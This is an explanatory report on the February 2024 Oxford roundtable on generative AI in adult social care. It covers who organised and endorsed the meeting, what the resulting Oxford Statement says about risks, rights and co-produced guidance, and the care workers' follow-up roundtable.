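# The February 2024 Oxford roundtable on generative AI in adult social care

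## Why the meeting was called

On 1 February 2024, about thirty people from across adult social care met at Reuben College, part of the University of Oxford, to discuss what it would mean to use generative AI responsibly in care. Adult social care is practical, personal and social support for adults who need help because of age, disability or illness. Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produces new text, images or other content on request. Three people organised the meeting: Caroline Green, a research fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI; Katie Thorn of the Digital Care Hub, which advises care providers on technology; and Daniel Casson, who runs the consultancy Casson Consulting. Later that month the group published a short text called the Oxford Statement.

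By February 2024, some care providers were already using chatbots to write records about the people they looked after, but had no guidance written for their sector.

### Adult social care

Adult social care includes help with everyday activities such as dressing, washing and eating, as well as emotional and social support. In her blog post of 19 February 2024, *Generative AI in Adult Social Care*, Green wrote that this care is meant to help people who are older, disabled or mentally ill stay independent, well and safe. She drew on a definition from the King's Fund, a health and care think tank. Green Templeton College's review *Long-term care challenges in the 2020s* notes that the term is broad and often used loosely, and adopts the King's Fund definition too.

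The adults who receive this support, whom the organisers call "people drawing on care", may live in a care home, attend a day centre or get help at home. Some of that help comes from care workers, who are paid to give care directly and usually work for a care provider, such as a care home or homecare agency. Much of it comes from unpaid carers, who are relatives, friends and neighbours. Central and local government set policy, help pay for care and oversee its quality. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates care in England.

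Green gave figures for the paid workforce and for unpaid carers. About 1.6 million people worked in adult social care in England, according to Skills for Care, the sector's workforce body, and the charity Carers UK counted about 5.7 million unpaid carers across the United Kingdom. Although the figures cover different areas and do not give an exact ratio, unpaid carers clearly outnumber paid workers. Guidance for employers alone would therefore have missed most of the people who give care.

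Care includes how a caregiver treats someone as well as the tasks they complete. The University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Green is keeping social care human* (2025) profiles Green, whose doctorate was on human rights in care homes, and uses the example of help with a shower. The shower gets the person clean, but whether they feel comfortable or ashamed afterwards depends on how the caregiver treated them. A tool that speeds up care tasks can therefore still make the care worse.

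### Generative AI in care by early 2024

Care homes had used other kinds of AI for some time, including systems that detect falls or look for signs of pain in people who cannot describe it. Generative AI instead creates new content in response to a request the user types, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next.

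The organisers and their colleagues described what they saw as the limits of these systems in *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, a 2025 white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI. They thought a language model was very good at predicting sequences of words but did not understand the world and could not put a person's situation in context. It could also "hallucinate", meaning produce plausible but untrue statements. The group at the 2024 meeting had taken a similar view of the chatbots of that time, saying that their output could reproduce bias and was not always truthful or safe.

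The Oxford Statement (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024) reported that chatbots were already being used in care to generate care plans and write meeting notes. A care plan records a person's needs and wishes and how their care will be given. The evidence for other uses comes from after the meeting, when the organisers' project interviewed care workers and listened to care providers, unpaid carers and people drawing on care. Some used chatbots for letters and emails, some typed in the symptoms of a person they supported to get ideas about what might be wrong, and some talked to chatbots about their own mental health.

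Many care workers said they had not yet started to use generative AI, mainly because they were unsure which policies applied and already had other systems to help them. The interviewers heard that drafting plans and notes with a chatbot was especially common among care workers whose first language was not English. A chatbot could save them time and also help them with the written English their job required.

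Green had also found in a pilot study that some care providers had been using chatbots such as ChatGPT to create care plans, according to Reuben College's *AI in Social Care event at Reuben opens up discussion*. The college did not describe the study's design or sample, and neither did Green or the university in the articles they published about the meeting that February. The finding does not show how common the practice was.

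Citing the study, Reuben College warned that staff might breach confidentiality by entering personal data and that carers might cause harm by following faulty guidance. It also said AI could relieve heavy paperwork and help people without medical expertise look after relatives better. Its only concrete example of a benefit was a phone app that uses facial recognition to detect pain. The app does not write care plans, so it is weak support for using chatbots to write them. The college credited the research with helping to open up discussion of AI in care, but the organisers did not mention the study in their joint account of how the meeting came about.

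### A care plan written with a chatbot

A hypothetical case shows where the dangers the group named would arise. The deputy manager of a care home has to write a care plan for a new resident, a woman of 84 with early dementia who has fallen twice in the past year. The deputy manager opens a public chatbot, types in what the staff know about the resident and asks for a plan.

Personal data is at risk as soon as the deputy manager starts typing. The resident's name, diagnosis and history of falls go to a technology company, and the manager may have no clear idea how it stores, uses or shares them. Leaving out the name helps, but the white paper warned that sophisticated analysis can sometimes re-identify people from anonymised data.

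Nobody has asked the resident whether she agrees. The group wanted informed consent from the people the output is about, but her dementia complicates this because she may need help to understand what she is agreeing to. As late as April 2025, the white paper treated AI's implications for mental capacity law as unsettled. That law governs decisions by and for people in her position.

The chatbot then returns a tidy plan, part of which may be invented, such as an instruction to thicken her drinks when no one has found that she has trouble swallowing. Other advice may be poor without being invented. The white paper gives the example of asking a chatbot how to help someone get up after a fall, whose answer could sound reasonable without being the safest method. The chatbot might also keep recommending an old method if good practice had changed since the developers trained the model.

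Bias is harder to catch because every sentence in a biased plan can be true. The plan might give this woman's needs less emphasis than it would give a man's. The group named bias as a risk in 2024, and research on social care has since given the concern some support. Birdie, a company that sells software to homecare agencies, published *The future of AI in social care* in March 2026. In an interview for it, Green cited a study by Sam Rickman in which some generative AI systems gave more prominence to men's care needs than to women's.

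The deputy manager can keep these faults in the text from affecting the resident by checking the draft against the home's own assessment of her and correcting it. The group still worried that people would not check. Night staff who have never met the resident would then thicken her drinks because that was in the plan.

The deputy manager saves the time it would have taken to write the plan from scratch. Green has described tools that let care workers record a person's day and receive a finished plan or report, "instead of having to write it all out by hand". She gave no figure for the time saved. A careful review takes up some of that time, so staff who turn to a chatbot because they are short of time are the ones most tempted to skip it.

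In the statement, the group separated dangers in the technology, such as bias and untrue or unsafe content, from dangers in how people used it, such as entering personal data, failing to get consent and failing to check the output. A care home can train its deputy manager to leave out names and read drafts closely, but it cannot remove bias from a model that another company built. This was one reason to want technology companies in the discussion as well as care providers.

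### The organisers' reasons

Green, Thorn and Casson explained their motives in a joint article for Charity Digital after the meeting. They began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which in their view affected everyone in social care. Earlier AI had mostly come into care as a product that a provider chose and installed, such as a fall detector, but a care worker could start using a free chatbot on a phone without the employer's approval or knowledge.

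In February 2024 the University of Oxford's *Experts call for responsible use of generative AI in adult social care* reported that no guidelines existed on what responsible use of generative AI meant in social care, whether for people using services, care providers, family carers or technology developers. Green said there that inappropriate use put some of the values that define good care at risk, and that the sector had to close the gap in guidance quickly. Thorn and Casson gave the same reason in later slides for the Digital Care Hub, writing that the project was there to "fill the void of good practice understanding and regulation".

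Data protection law already covered anyone who put personal details into a chatbot, but there was no account of how such general rules, or the law on care itself, applied to a care home or a homecare visit. There was still none more than a year after the meeting. According to the April 2025 white paper, the UK had no AI law, the data protection and competition regulators had each published their own approach to AI, and the CQC had yet to publish clear guidance on bringing AI into care. Nobody had settled what AI meant for the Care Act 2014, the main law on adult social care in England, and official guidance came later.

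Because of this uncertainty, some people used chatbots without safeguards, while others, such as the care workers who told interviewers that they were unsure of the policies, went without a tool that might have helped them. Research offered little guidance. *Conversational Systems for Social Care in Older Adults*, a later plan for a literature review, reported that the effectiveness and acceptability of chatbots in social care remained poorly understood.

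The organisers called the meeting as a precaution. Neither Green's blog post, the university's report nor the Oxford Statement describes anyone harmed by a chatbot-written care plan. Green thought waiting for harm would be worse than acting early: "We need to respond now, not only when we see people being harmed." A sceptic could answer that rules made before the harm is known may aim at the wrong things and keep useful tools from an overstretched workforce. Green also expected AI to bring benefits, including helping people stay in their own homes for longer, and she wanted guidance partly so that the sector could get them.

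The organisers gave one more reason in their joint article, and it did the most to shape the plan for the meeting. They wrote that new technology had been brought into care in the past without involving all the groups it affected, and that they did not want to repeat the mistake. They named no particular product or project, so it is hard to judge how common or serious those failures were. Green has since described the kind of failure she has in mind. *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, 2026), published under her fuller surname, describes a care worker who ends a twelve-hour night shift with an hour of paperwork that a new AI transcription tool was supposed to handle. The tool saves time according to a dashboard, but nobody had asked her, or the people she cares for, what they needed.

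She and three co-authors later generalised the point in a medical journal paper, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues, 2026). They argued that most approaches to AI in long-term care start from a perceived problem, such as staff shortages, and look for efficiency. This can bring benefits, but it tends to overlook the wider setting and can lower the quality of care. They proposed starting from the values of care and then asking where AI fits. The paper appeared two years after the meeting and develops the organisers' early motive further than they had in 2024.

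Their remedy was co-production, which means making decisions or writing guidance with the people affected as equal partners. It goes further than consultation, in which a care home might buy a note-taking system and then ask residents for their opinion. In co-production, residents and care workers would help decide what problem needed solving and whether a note-taking system was the answer. Green argued that people who draw on care and those who give it were needed to identify which values to protect, and that technology companies were needed to work out how to design for them. She also saw co-production as a challenge to existing power differences between these groups. Co-production is difficult to do well and needs careful management of the people involved and a thorough ethical framework.

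The three organisers believed that together they could reach enough of these groups to make a start, and they set out to bring representatives of each to a roundtable in early February 2024.

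## The meeting of 1 February 2024 and who took part

### The three organisers

Green, who worked at the Institute for Ethics in AI, brought the meeting to Reuben College, where she was a research fellow, according to the University of Oxford. She had studied law, human rights and gerontology (the study of ageing). The speaker biographies for the institute's *AI in Social Care Summit 2025* also list a master's degree in investigative journalism. She could contribute expertise in ethics and research, but academics don't have direct contact with thousands of care homes and homecare agencies.

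Thorn ran projects at the Digital Care Hub and had worked in nursing homes. *AI Projects*, a set of Digital Care Hub slides from mid-2024, describes the hub as a project of the Care Provider Alliance, which represents care providers. According to the slides, the hub covered almost 10,000 organisations, with more than 600,000 staff and about a million people in their care. The slides carry the motto "Run by social care providers for social care providers", but the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England funded the hub.

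Casson was the independent one of the three organisers. He set up Casson Consulting in April 2019 and works with technology companies, councils, care providers and people who draw on care. Much of that work involves bringing them together. "I love bringing small groups together in any format," he wrote in his profile for the Global Observatory of Long-Term Care, GOLTC's *Daniel Casson*. He was not entirely separate from the other organisers, as the same profile describes him as part of the Digital Care Hub and an adviser to Care England, an association of care providers.

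His business also gave him ties to technology suppliers. In *From Promise to Practice*, an article on the website of the software company The Access Group, Casson (2026) described his consultancy's work with the company and the roundtables he runs with it, and spoke well of its products. The Access Group had endorsed the Oxford Statement. The article was published two years after the meeting and does not show that he was working with the company in February 2024. It does show him as a consultant with clients among the suppliers, which helps him persuade them to come but also gives him an interest in their doing well.

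Equal credit for Green, Thorn and Casson is better supported, though some accounts give Green most of it. The version of the statement on the website of the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) lists Green, the college, the Digital Care Hub and Casson Consulting as organisers, but not Thorn. Seex named only Green in *Generative AI and social care*, a trade editor's newsletter. *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2025) describes the institute as the lead and the other two organisations as partners. Thorn wrote in *Into Perspective* that all three bodies led the project jointly. In their joint article for Charity Digital, Green, Thorn and Casson call themselves "the three joint co-ordinators", and Green had named both colleagues in her blog post that February.

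### What the day was for, and who was asked

The people involved have given different accounts of the meeting's purpose. The Homecare Association (2024), which represents homecare agencies, told its members on 22 February that the main aim had been to agree a shared position statement on what responsible AI looks like in the sector. Two years later Emmer De Albuquerque Green wrote that the roundtable was the first phase of a longer collaboration and that the goal of this phase was "not to produce outputs". She and her colleagues had wanted to build trust and connections between parts of the sector that seldom talked to each other, so that they could then have an honest conversation.

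A third version, which the University of Oxford published in February 2024, says the aim was to reach a collective understanding of generative AI's role in care and to discuss its challenges, its benefits and the uses that might be viable. Scottish Care's *Statement on the responsible use of generative AI in social care published* and the newsletter by Seex describe the aim in the same words. All three probably drew on one text that the organisers had sent round, so they count as a single account.

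The Homecare Association's notice contains careless errors. It dates the meeting to "last month", although both the meeting and the notice date from February, and the phrase "will co-hosted" appears in its first sentence. Someone seems to have adapted an announcement written before the meeting. If so, the aim it gives may be the one the organisers advertised beforehand, which would make the notice better evidence of their original intention.

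Green's later account of a first meeting devoted to trust suits the argument she was making. She was presenting the collaboration as an example of attentiveness, by which she meant noticing who is missing and listening before trying to solve anything. But she also counted a published statement among the results of the first phase, and it was online by 19 February, when she linked to it from her blog. That was at most eighteen days after the meeting, which suggests the group may already have had an output in mind when it met.

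In their joint article for Charity Digital, the organisers wrote that they had wanted to develop "a learning and action network" for the care sector, and they called the statement a starting point. They probably wanted both the relationships and the statement, and Green later gave more weight to the relationships because the project had by then lasted much longer than it took to draft one page.

The accounts also differ on how people came to attend. In 2026 Green wrote of an open invitation to the long-term care community. According to the joint article, the organisers set out to bring in representatives of each group, which sounds more like approaching people they had chosen. Nunwick (2024), in *Oxford University calls for ethical AI in social care*, reported that the participants "came forward", but a journalist's wording is weak evidence for an open call.

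The organisers may have both announced the event and telephoned the people they most wanted. Green may also have been thinking of the later stages. According to the 2025 white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI, any organisation or individual could join the collaboration, including its steering group. Private technology companies in the steering group had to accept special terms so that none gained an unfair advantage. None of these accounts reproduces the early 2024 invitation or identifies who received it.

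If the organisers picked the guests, the gaps in attendance reflect the limits of their contacts, but if anyone could come, they reflect who heard about the meeting and could spare a working day in Oxford. Sparing the day is easier for the head of a trade association than for a homecare worker paid by the hour, or for someone whose husband has dementia and cannot be left alone. The Care Workers' Charity's *Care Workers on The Ethical use of AI in Social Care* describes a later roundtable at which the charity paid care workers for their time and covered their expenses. The organisers' accounts of the 1 February meeting mention no such help.

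### The working day

The fullest first-hand account of the day is only a few sentences in the Charity Digital article. The three organisers led "a day's working group of about 30 people", who pooled their ideas, and the Oxford Statement came out of that group. Reuben College called the meeting the first of a planned series of roundtables.

The group discussed how people in care were already using generative AI and weighed the benefits against the difficulties. Green later added that they had talked about people's hopes and fears. The Digital Care Hub slides, which come from the same project a few months later, don't record what anyone said on 1 February, but they give an idea of the uses Thorn's organisation was hearing about after the meeting. Care organisations were using chatbots to answer enquiries, summarise meetings and draft policies, and some were making pictures and games with residents.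 The hub listed "disempowering staff" as a risk, along with the more familiar problems of bias and invented content.

The organisers recalled that the focus on the word "responsible" had been a key part of the day, and that the discussion had led to the assertion that responsible use should be "a given" whenever AI comes into health or social care. They did not record who made this point or whether anyone disputed it. The group kept the word rather than dropping it as redundant. It treated the duty as settled and the difficulty as working out what the duty requires, for instance of a manager who wants a chatbot to draft a care plan. The group called for a shared understanding of responsible use, although the collaboration did not publish a definition until 2025.

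The accounts of the day that the organisers, the university and the college published include no agenda, minutes or list of speakers. They also do not record whether the thirty participants worked as one group or several, whether anyone demonstrated a chatbot, who drafted the statement, or whether it was drafted at the meeting or over the following days.

The published accounts do not mention any disagreement. The Homecare Association reported that all parties had agreed on the urgent need for a shared framework, and the statement also presents this as the group's agreed view. It is easier to agree that guidance is needed than to agree on whether a chatbot should write care plans at all. A software supplier and a care worker might well have differed on the second question, but no published account shows how the discussion of it went.

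Casson does not describe the meeting in his GOLTC profile or in his article for The Access Group. In the profile he calls himself a co-founder of the project, and in the article he explains its principle that AI should enhance the human work of care.

Donald Macaskill, the chief executive of Scottish Care, which represents care providers in Scotland, wrote in his post for the organisation, *Ai and social care*, that he "was pleased to be part of the event". He then argued for a human rights approach to AI and said little about what happened at the meeting.

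### Who was in the room

Nearly every account gives the figure thirty, but they differ on what it refers to. The statement refers to "representatives of thirty organisations and individuals working in Adult Social Care", which could mean thirty in total or thirty organisations plus some individuals. Green's blog post refers to "thirty organisations and representatives of people in Adult Social Care". The Digital Care Hub slides mention representatives from thirty organisations but no individuals. The joint article refers first to a group of thirty organisations and then to about thirty people.

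The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care Summit 2025* page gives a slightly higher figure, stating that the organisers brought together "over 30 organisations and individuals" in February 2024. Nunwick had used "over 30" within weeks of the meeting, so the larger figure is not purely a late exaggeration. The evidence best fits about thirty people, most of them sent by an organisation. This is the organisers' own estimate of the number they led that day, and it agrees with the other figures if most organisations sent one person.

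The participants' backgrounds are harder to establish. In Charity Digital, the organisers listed academics, technologists, carers, people who use care and support, and advisory bodies. In British usage, "carers" can mean care workers or unpaid carers, and the organisers did not say which they meant. The statement names care workers and family carers separately, but only in discussing the groups still to be involved.

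The statement also describes the participants as people "working in" adult social care. Taken literally, that excludes anyone who attended because they received care, but the wording may just be imprecise. The organisers, who were at the meeting, later wrote that the group included people who use care, though they gave no names or numbers. Their account is reason to believe that at least one or two attended.

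The group's later statement does not establish whether people drawing on care, care workers and family caregivers attended on 1 February. The group promised to involve them, which might suggest that they had been absent. But it also promised to involve academics and technology companies, and at least one academic, Green, had helped to run the meeting. The list suggests that the organisers did not think they had heard enough from any of these groups at one roundtable.

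A list of participants would answer most of these questions, but there is none in the statement or in the reports by Green, the university, the college and the three organisers jointly.

### The endorsers

The nearest substitute is the list of organisations that endorsed the statement, which has 26 entries on the Institute for Ethics in AI's website. The table below sorts them by their main activity.

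| Type | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Associations of care providers and bodies they run | 8 | ARC England, Association of Mental Health Providers, Care England, Digital Care Hub, Homecare Association, National Care Association, National Care Forum, Scottish Care |
| Care providers | 5 | BelleVie Care, Dementia Support, Essex Cares, Orchard Care Homes, Rowcroft Hospice |
| Technology suppliers and their trade body | 5 | The Access Group, InvictIQ, PredicAire, System C, TEC Services Association |
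| Bodies concerned with council services, workforce skills or good practice | 4 | Association of Directors of Adult Social Services (ADASS), Partners in Care and Health, Skills for Care, Social Care Institute for Excellence |
| Research centres | 1 | IMPACT and the Centre for Care, University of Sheffield (a joint entry) |
| Workforce charity | 1 | The Care Workers' Charity |
| Consultancy | 1 | Casson Consulting |
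| Media | 1 | The Caring View, an online show about social care |

The list does not show who attended the meeting. On 19 February Green invited her readers to join the group and endorse the statement through a link, so an organisation could sign without having sent anyone to Oxford. Vic Rayner, the chief executive of the National Care Forum, gave Seex's newsletter a warm endorsement that welcomed the benefits of AI and urged caution in some areas, but the newsletter does not say that she attended. Someone who attended might also have chosen not to sign, or have lacked the authority to sign for an employer.

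The published totals for endorsing organisations also differ. In February 2024 the University of Oxford reported endorsements from "over 23 participating organisations", which implies that the endorsers had also taken part. The April 2025 white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI gives more than 30, and Emmer De Albuquerque Green in 2026 gives approximately 30. The list on the institute's web page still had 26 entries in October 2026, when the institute was still adding news to the page. Later signatures could easily explain the rise from 23 to 26, but the gap between 26 and more than 30 is harder to explain. Counting IMPACT and the Centre for Care separately makes 27. Partners in Care and Health is a partnership between the Local Government Association and ADASS. ADASS has its own entry, so counting the Local Government Association as well makes 28. Some endorsers may never have been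 added to the web page, or the organisers may have confused the thirty who met with the organisations that signed.

Even so, the list shows whose support the organisers had secured. Half the entries are care providers or bodies that represent them. The organisers did not mention providers when they described the group for Charity Digital, unless they meant "advisory bodies" to cover provider associations. Technology suppliers and their trade body make up almost a fifth of the list. Two of the 26 entries, the Digital Care Hub and Casson Consulting, are affiliated with the organisers. Scottish Care is the only provider association from outside England. No regulator or central government department signed.

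None of the 26 listed organisations appears to be led by people who draw on care or by unpaid carers, although Dementia Support and the Social Care Institute for Excellence work on behalf of people who need care. The Care Workers' Charity helps the paid workforce. Carers UK, whose count of unpaid carers Green had quoted, is not on the list. Unpaid carers and people who draw on care may have come to Reuben College as individuals, which the words "organisations and individuals" allow for, but the list names only organisations.

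## What the Oxford Statement said

The statement these organisations endorsed is about a page long. The group first described the risks of generative AI, then set out an idea of good care, listed what the sector needed and promised to involve more people in producing it. The group wrote mainly about chatbots and asked others in social care to start similar research and discussion about other types of AI.

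### Risks and rights

The group first accepted that chatbots had many possible uses in care. It then divided the risks into those that came with the technology and those that came from careless use. Without careful oversight and transparency, the group wrote, these risks could directly affect people's human rights. They could also affect safeguarding (protecting adults from abuse and neglect), data privacy and security, equality, choice and control, and the quality of care. The Institute for Ethics in AI hosts the statement on its website.

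The group did not match each risk to a right, but most of the pairs are easy to work out. Personal data in a public chatbot threatens privacy, a biased care plan threatens equality, and a plan that nobody has discussed with the resident takes away some of her control. Conflicts between items on the list are harder to resolve, because the group set no order of priority. For example, the hypothetical 84-year-old resident who has fallen twice might want to walk in the garden alone. Safeguarding is a reason for someone to go with her, but choice and control are reasons to let her decide.

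The Oxford Statement's most urgent demand was that care providers and technology suppliers building chatbots into their services develop specialist skills immediately, months before any shared framework could be ready.

### The purpose of AI in care

The group wanted to put a definition of care at the centre of any shared understanding of responsible use. It said the definition should recognise the central role of human rights and trusting relationships, above all between the person drawing on care and the person providing it. These relationships also included those with family carers, social workers, inspectors and the commissioners who buy care on behalf of public bodies. The group said AI should serve values such as autonomy, wellbeing and person-centredness (fitting care to the individual).

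Under this approach, a care home manager considering a new tool would ask first whether it helps staff and residents know and trust each other, and only then how fast it writes. But the group described what the definition should contain without writing it, and did not define "responsible use" either.

The group described the proper role of AI as "augmentation". It said AI should improve care, help people drawing on care to lead better and more autonomous lives, and support caregivers and their wellbeing. Augmentation is usually contrasted with automation, in which a machine takes over the work. Thorn later wrote, similarly, that AI must support the human relationships in care and not replace them.

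It can be hard to tell whether a tool meets this standard. In a council pilot in Swindon, social workers who used an AI tool spent 63% less time on administration, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The time needed to write up an assessment of someone's care needs fell from 4 hours to 1.5. That is augmentation if the social workers spend the saved hours with people. But the assessment conversation was also cut from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, and that conversation is part of the relationship the group wanted to protect. The department counted the shorter conversations as a gain and did not report what the people being assessed thought of them.

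The group also wanted augmentation to be the "primary purpose" of AI, which leaves room for other purposes, such as saving money. The group did not mention jobs or staffing levels. Donald Macaskill, the Scottish Care chief executive who attended the meeting, raised both a year later in Scottish Care's *Can Ai enhance the humanness of care?*. He wrote of a very real fear that people would lose their jobs and that those receiving care would lose continuity, although he thought AI could make more time for human contact.

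### The commitments and the deadline

The group listed six things that the sector needed:

- a shared, co-produced framework to underpin the responsible use of generative AI, "over the next six months (autumn 2024)"
- practical guidelines on appropriate use, also co-produced
- a plan to train the whole sector in using the technology
- a roadmap of existing uses
- clarity about the position of government and the regulator
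- a collection of lessons from around the world

The group could produce most of these itself, but only the government and the CQC could decide their own positions. The "roadmap" was to cover existing uses, so it was less forward-looking than its name suggests.

The deadline is slightly inconsistent, because six months from the meeting would have ended in early August, before autumn. The group explicitly set it only for the framework, though it also referred to six months of work on generative AI in general. Reuben College described a more ambitious commitment to define responsible use, spread knowledge of it and put it into practice, all within six months. The safest reading is that the group promised a framework by autumn 2024 and gave no separate date for the other five items.

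The group mostly wrote about what "we need" rather than making promises. Its firmest commitment was to run "a co-production and consultation process" to develop and share these resources. The process would involve people drawing on care, care workers, family caregivers, technology companies, advocacy and representative groups, government and regulators, and academics, "amongst others". The list does not name care providers, probably because they and their associations were already well represented.

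The groups listed in the promise to involve "more people and organisations" include academics, who were certainly at Reuben College, so being listed is not evidence that a group was missing. The promise also doesn't show that the few who came could speak for everyone in their position.

The group did not say who would be an equal partner in co-production and who would only be consulted. It wanted the fuller vision of care to be co-produced, but it had already chosen human rights, relationships and augmentation as starting points. These ideas are broad enough to include workload and pay, though a care worker who joined later and cared most about those issues would have had to make the connection herself.

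### What the group left open

The statement contains no prohibitions, though the group called it inappropriate or irresponsible to enter personal data or skip checks. The group mentioned care plans written by chatbots as an example of the technology's many possibilities. Green was more cautious when she spoke for herself. In a March 2024 Guardian article, excerpted by Patient Safety Learning (2024), she said that AI might let people revisit care plans more often, but that "at the moment, I wouldn't encourage anyone to do that". She warned that a chatbot might learn from personal data and later reveal it to somebody else. Some software suppliers would probably have found it harder to endorse a statement that care homes should wait.

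The group also did not say whether the manager, the care home or the company behind the chatbot would be liable if an invented instruction in a care plan harmed a resident. The April 2025 white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI described responsibility as shared among government, developers, users and others, and called for systems to hold them to account, but it did not specify where a resident's family should complain.

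The statement placed no enforceable obligations on its endorsers beyond existing law. Endorsers did not have to report on their progress, and the group set up no body to check whether they followed the statement.

### Macaskill's human rights argument

Macaskill addressed some of these gaps in a post for Scottish Care after the meeting. He rejected both a ban on AI in care and an uncritical welcome. He argued that bans rarely work. He also noted that people had once feared transplant surgery would take away something uniquely human, but transplants had since become normal. He wanted a framework based on human rights, and noted that there was little research or writing on what that would mean for AI in social care.

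He built his own on the PANEL principles, an established way of putting human rights into practice. The Australian Human Rights Commission supports them, and Scotland adopted them in its National Dementia Strategy. The table gives their meanings from the Scottish Human Rights Commission's introductory leaflet, *A human rights based approach*.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Participation | People have a part in decisions that affect their rights. |
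| Accountability | Someone monitors the effects on people's rights, and there are remedies when things go wrong. |
| Non-discrimination and equality | Organisations prevent and eliminate discrimination, and give priority to people who face the biggest barriers to their rights. |
| Empowerment | People understand their rights and have full support to help shape policy and practice. |
| Legality | The approach rests on legal rights in domestic and international law. |

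Participation matters to a care plan from the first conversation. Macaskill accepted that AI could help with a plan, as pens and iPads had, as long as it did not get in the way of the meeting between two people that produces the plan. A model trained on many people's records may suggest what usually suits an 84-year-old with dementia who has fallen twice, such as constant supervision outdoors. But the resident may want something unusual, and Macaskill insisted on leaving room for the person who contradicts the norm.

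To meet this standard, the deputy manager would ask the resident what she wants before opening the chatbot, then go through the draft with her and correct anything it gets wrong about her. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Based Approach* (2018), a self-assessment tool for organisations, adds that people need information in a form they can understand. The resident might need a short plain-English version and a relative or advocate with her. Organisations using the tool also consider whether people feel listened to even when the decision goes against them. If the home decides she cannot walk alone, it should be able to show her that it took her wish seriously.

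Accountability matters most when a care plan contains a mistake. In Scottish Care's *Human Rights Priorities for AI in Social Care*, written around the start of 2026, Macaskill gives the example of a council testing a language model that drafts care assessments from a worker's dictation. When the worker pauses, the model inserts "no risk of self neglect". The council has an "accountability map" showing who supplies the tool, who approves the risks, who investigates mistakes and how residents can complain, so the resident, the worker and the supplier meet to go back over what happened. The council then requires a social worker to confirm or delete every AI-generated statement about risk.

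The deputy manager could see from the same map who must approve the care plan and who must investigate if it is wrong. The map would also expose a weakness in using a free public chatbot, because the home probably could not call anyone from the company to such a meeting. The confirmation rule is limited too, because a tired social worker can confirm a false statement as easily as overlook it, but the council would at least know who had confirmed it.

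The Oxford group had already addressed much of what participation involves through co-production, and had named bias as a risk. Macaskill went further on accountability and legality. He called ethical approaches hugely valuable but "less than effective without robust legal and juridical protections". He wrote that legislators usually take years to catch up with a new technology, and that serious harm can happen in the meantime. He therefore wanted the sector to use existing human rights law firmly and to seek new legislation where that law fell short. In December 2024, in Scottish Care's *Ai and human rights*, he named implementation and enforcement as a continuing gap in AI ethics. By then he had chaired the working group that wrote the Oxford Project's principles, and he wanted someone to keep testing whether people were following them.

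He was less happy with the regulation of care itself. He wrote of a "regulatory noose" that sometimes stifles what people do and the risks they take, often in the name of safeguarding but frequently because services are protecting themselves. He seems to have had in mind people like the resident who wants to walk in the garden alone. He feared AI could tighten the noose by monitoring and assessing people without their direction.

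He asked for more law around AI and looser rules around care. These positions are in tension, but they are compatible if the law he wanted gives rights to individuals, such as a right to challenge an assessment, while the rules he disliked lead services to avoid every risk. He did not draw that distinction explicitly. Loosening safeguarding rules can also be dangerous, because some of them protect people who cannot easily protect themselves, including some people with dementia.

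### Guidance before the rules

Macaskill still supported starting with a voluntary effort. He thought the social care community could "self-police" its use of AI and set an example for others. Waiting for a law would have left staff who already used chatbots without guidance. People who work in or draw on care could also write guidance from their own experience and revise it as the technology changed.

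Careless organisations can ignore voluntary guidance. The collaboration itself later called for "clear and enforceable guidelines" in the April 2025 white paper, and asked UK governments to make a specific body responsible for closing the gaps in regulation.

Official guidance arrived in 2026, beginning in August with McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace's *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), addressed to health boards and councils in Scotland. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) followed in September. It tells care providers that a member of staff must review any care plan that AI has helped to write, and warns that there is little evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans. It also refers readers to the Oxford Project's guidance. In November the government published broader guidance for England, the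 Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), but it is non-statutory, so it lacks the force of law that Macaskill wanted.

In October 2026, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported on a survey of 26 care leaders by Care England, the Institute for Ethics in AI, the Digital Care Hub and Serene Care. The leaders named unclear and conflicting ideas of what AI governance requires as the greatest obstacle to using AI well. Many had written their own policies. The sample was small, two of the bodies behind the survey had organised the Oxford meeting, and the September guidance probably came too late to affect the answers.

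## How the wider care community was brought in

### The care workers' roundtable

In May 2024, three and a half months after the first meeting, 21 care workers from England, Wales and Scotland came to Reuben College for their own roundtable. Green told Birdie that the idea came from the monthly meetings of the project's steering group. The Care Workers' Charity and her institute thought that care workers should discuss AI together and say what they needed. The charity was the main organiser. It paid the care workers for their time and arranged dinner and a place to stay, which made the trip easier for people who lose wages when they take a day off.

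The event probably took place on 16 May, the date given in the Care Workers' Charity's *Launch of New Guidance and Statement of Expectations by Care Workers*. The statement that came out of the event, the charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI*, gives the date as both 16 and 17 May.

After a conversation about what generative AI is, the care workers formed their own working groups to talk among themselves. The organisers took notes, turned them into a text and sent it to everyone who had attended. The care workers approved the text, but the organisers had the first say in what to include.

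Before turning to AI, the care workers described days without breaks, unpaid training, missing sick pay, and sexual and verbal abuse at work. The organisers kept these accounts even though they had little to do with technology. The Oxford Statement had not mentioned pay or workload. The care workers connected both to AI by asking policy makers to balance investment in AI with more money to train and pay staff.

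They addressed their most detailed demands to employers. They wanted clear policies on whether, when and how staff could use AI, and training at several levels, with basic awareness for everyone in a company that uses it. They also wanted AI to be covered in the Care Certificate, the standard induction training for care workers. They asked that anyone expected to use AI have a work device rather than rely on a personal phone, and that employers cover data and software costs.

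The care workers also wanted employers to take full responsibility for any harm from AI if staff had followed the procedures correctly. Suppose a care home requires staff to check AI-written care plans against its own assessments, and a care worker does so but misses an instruction the AI made up. The home would then be responsible for any harm that resulted. But if a home had no policy, its staff would have no procedures to follow and so would not be protected. The care workers told their peers to get an employer's written permission before using generative AI.

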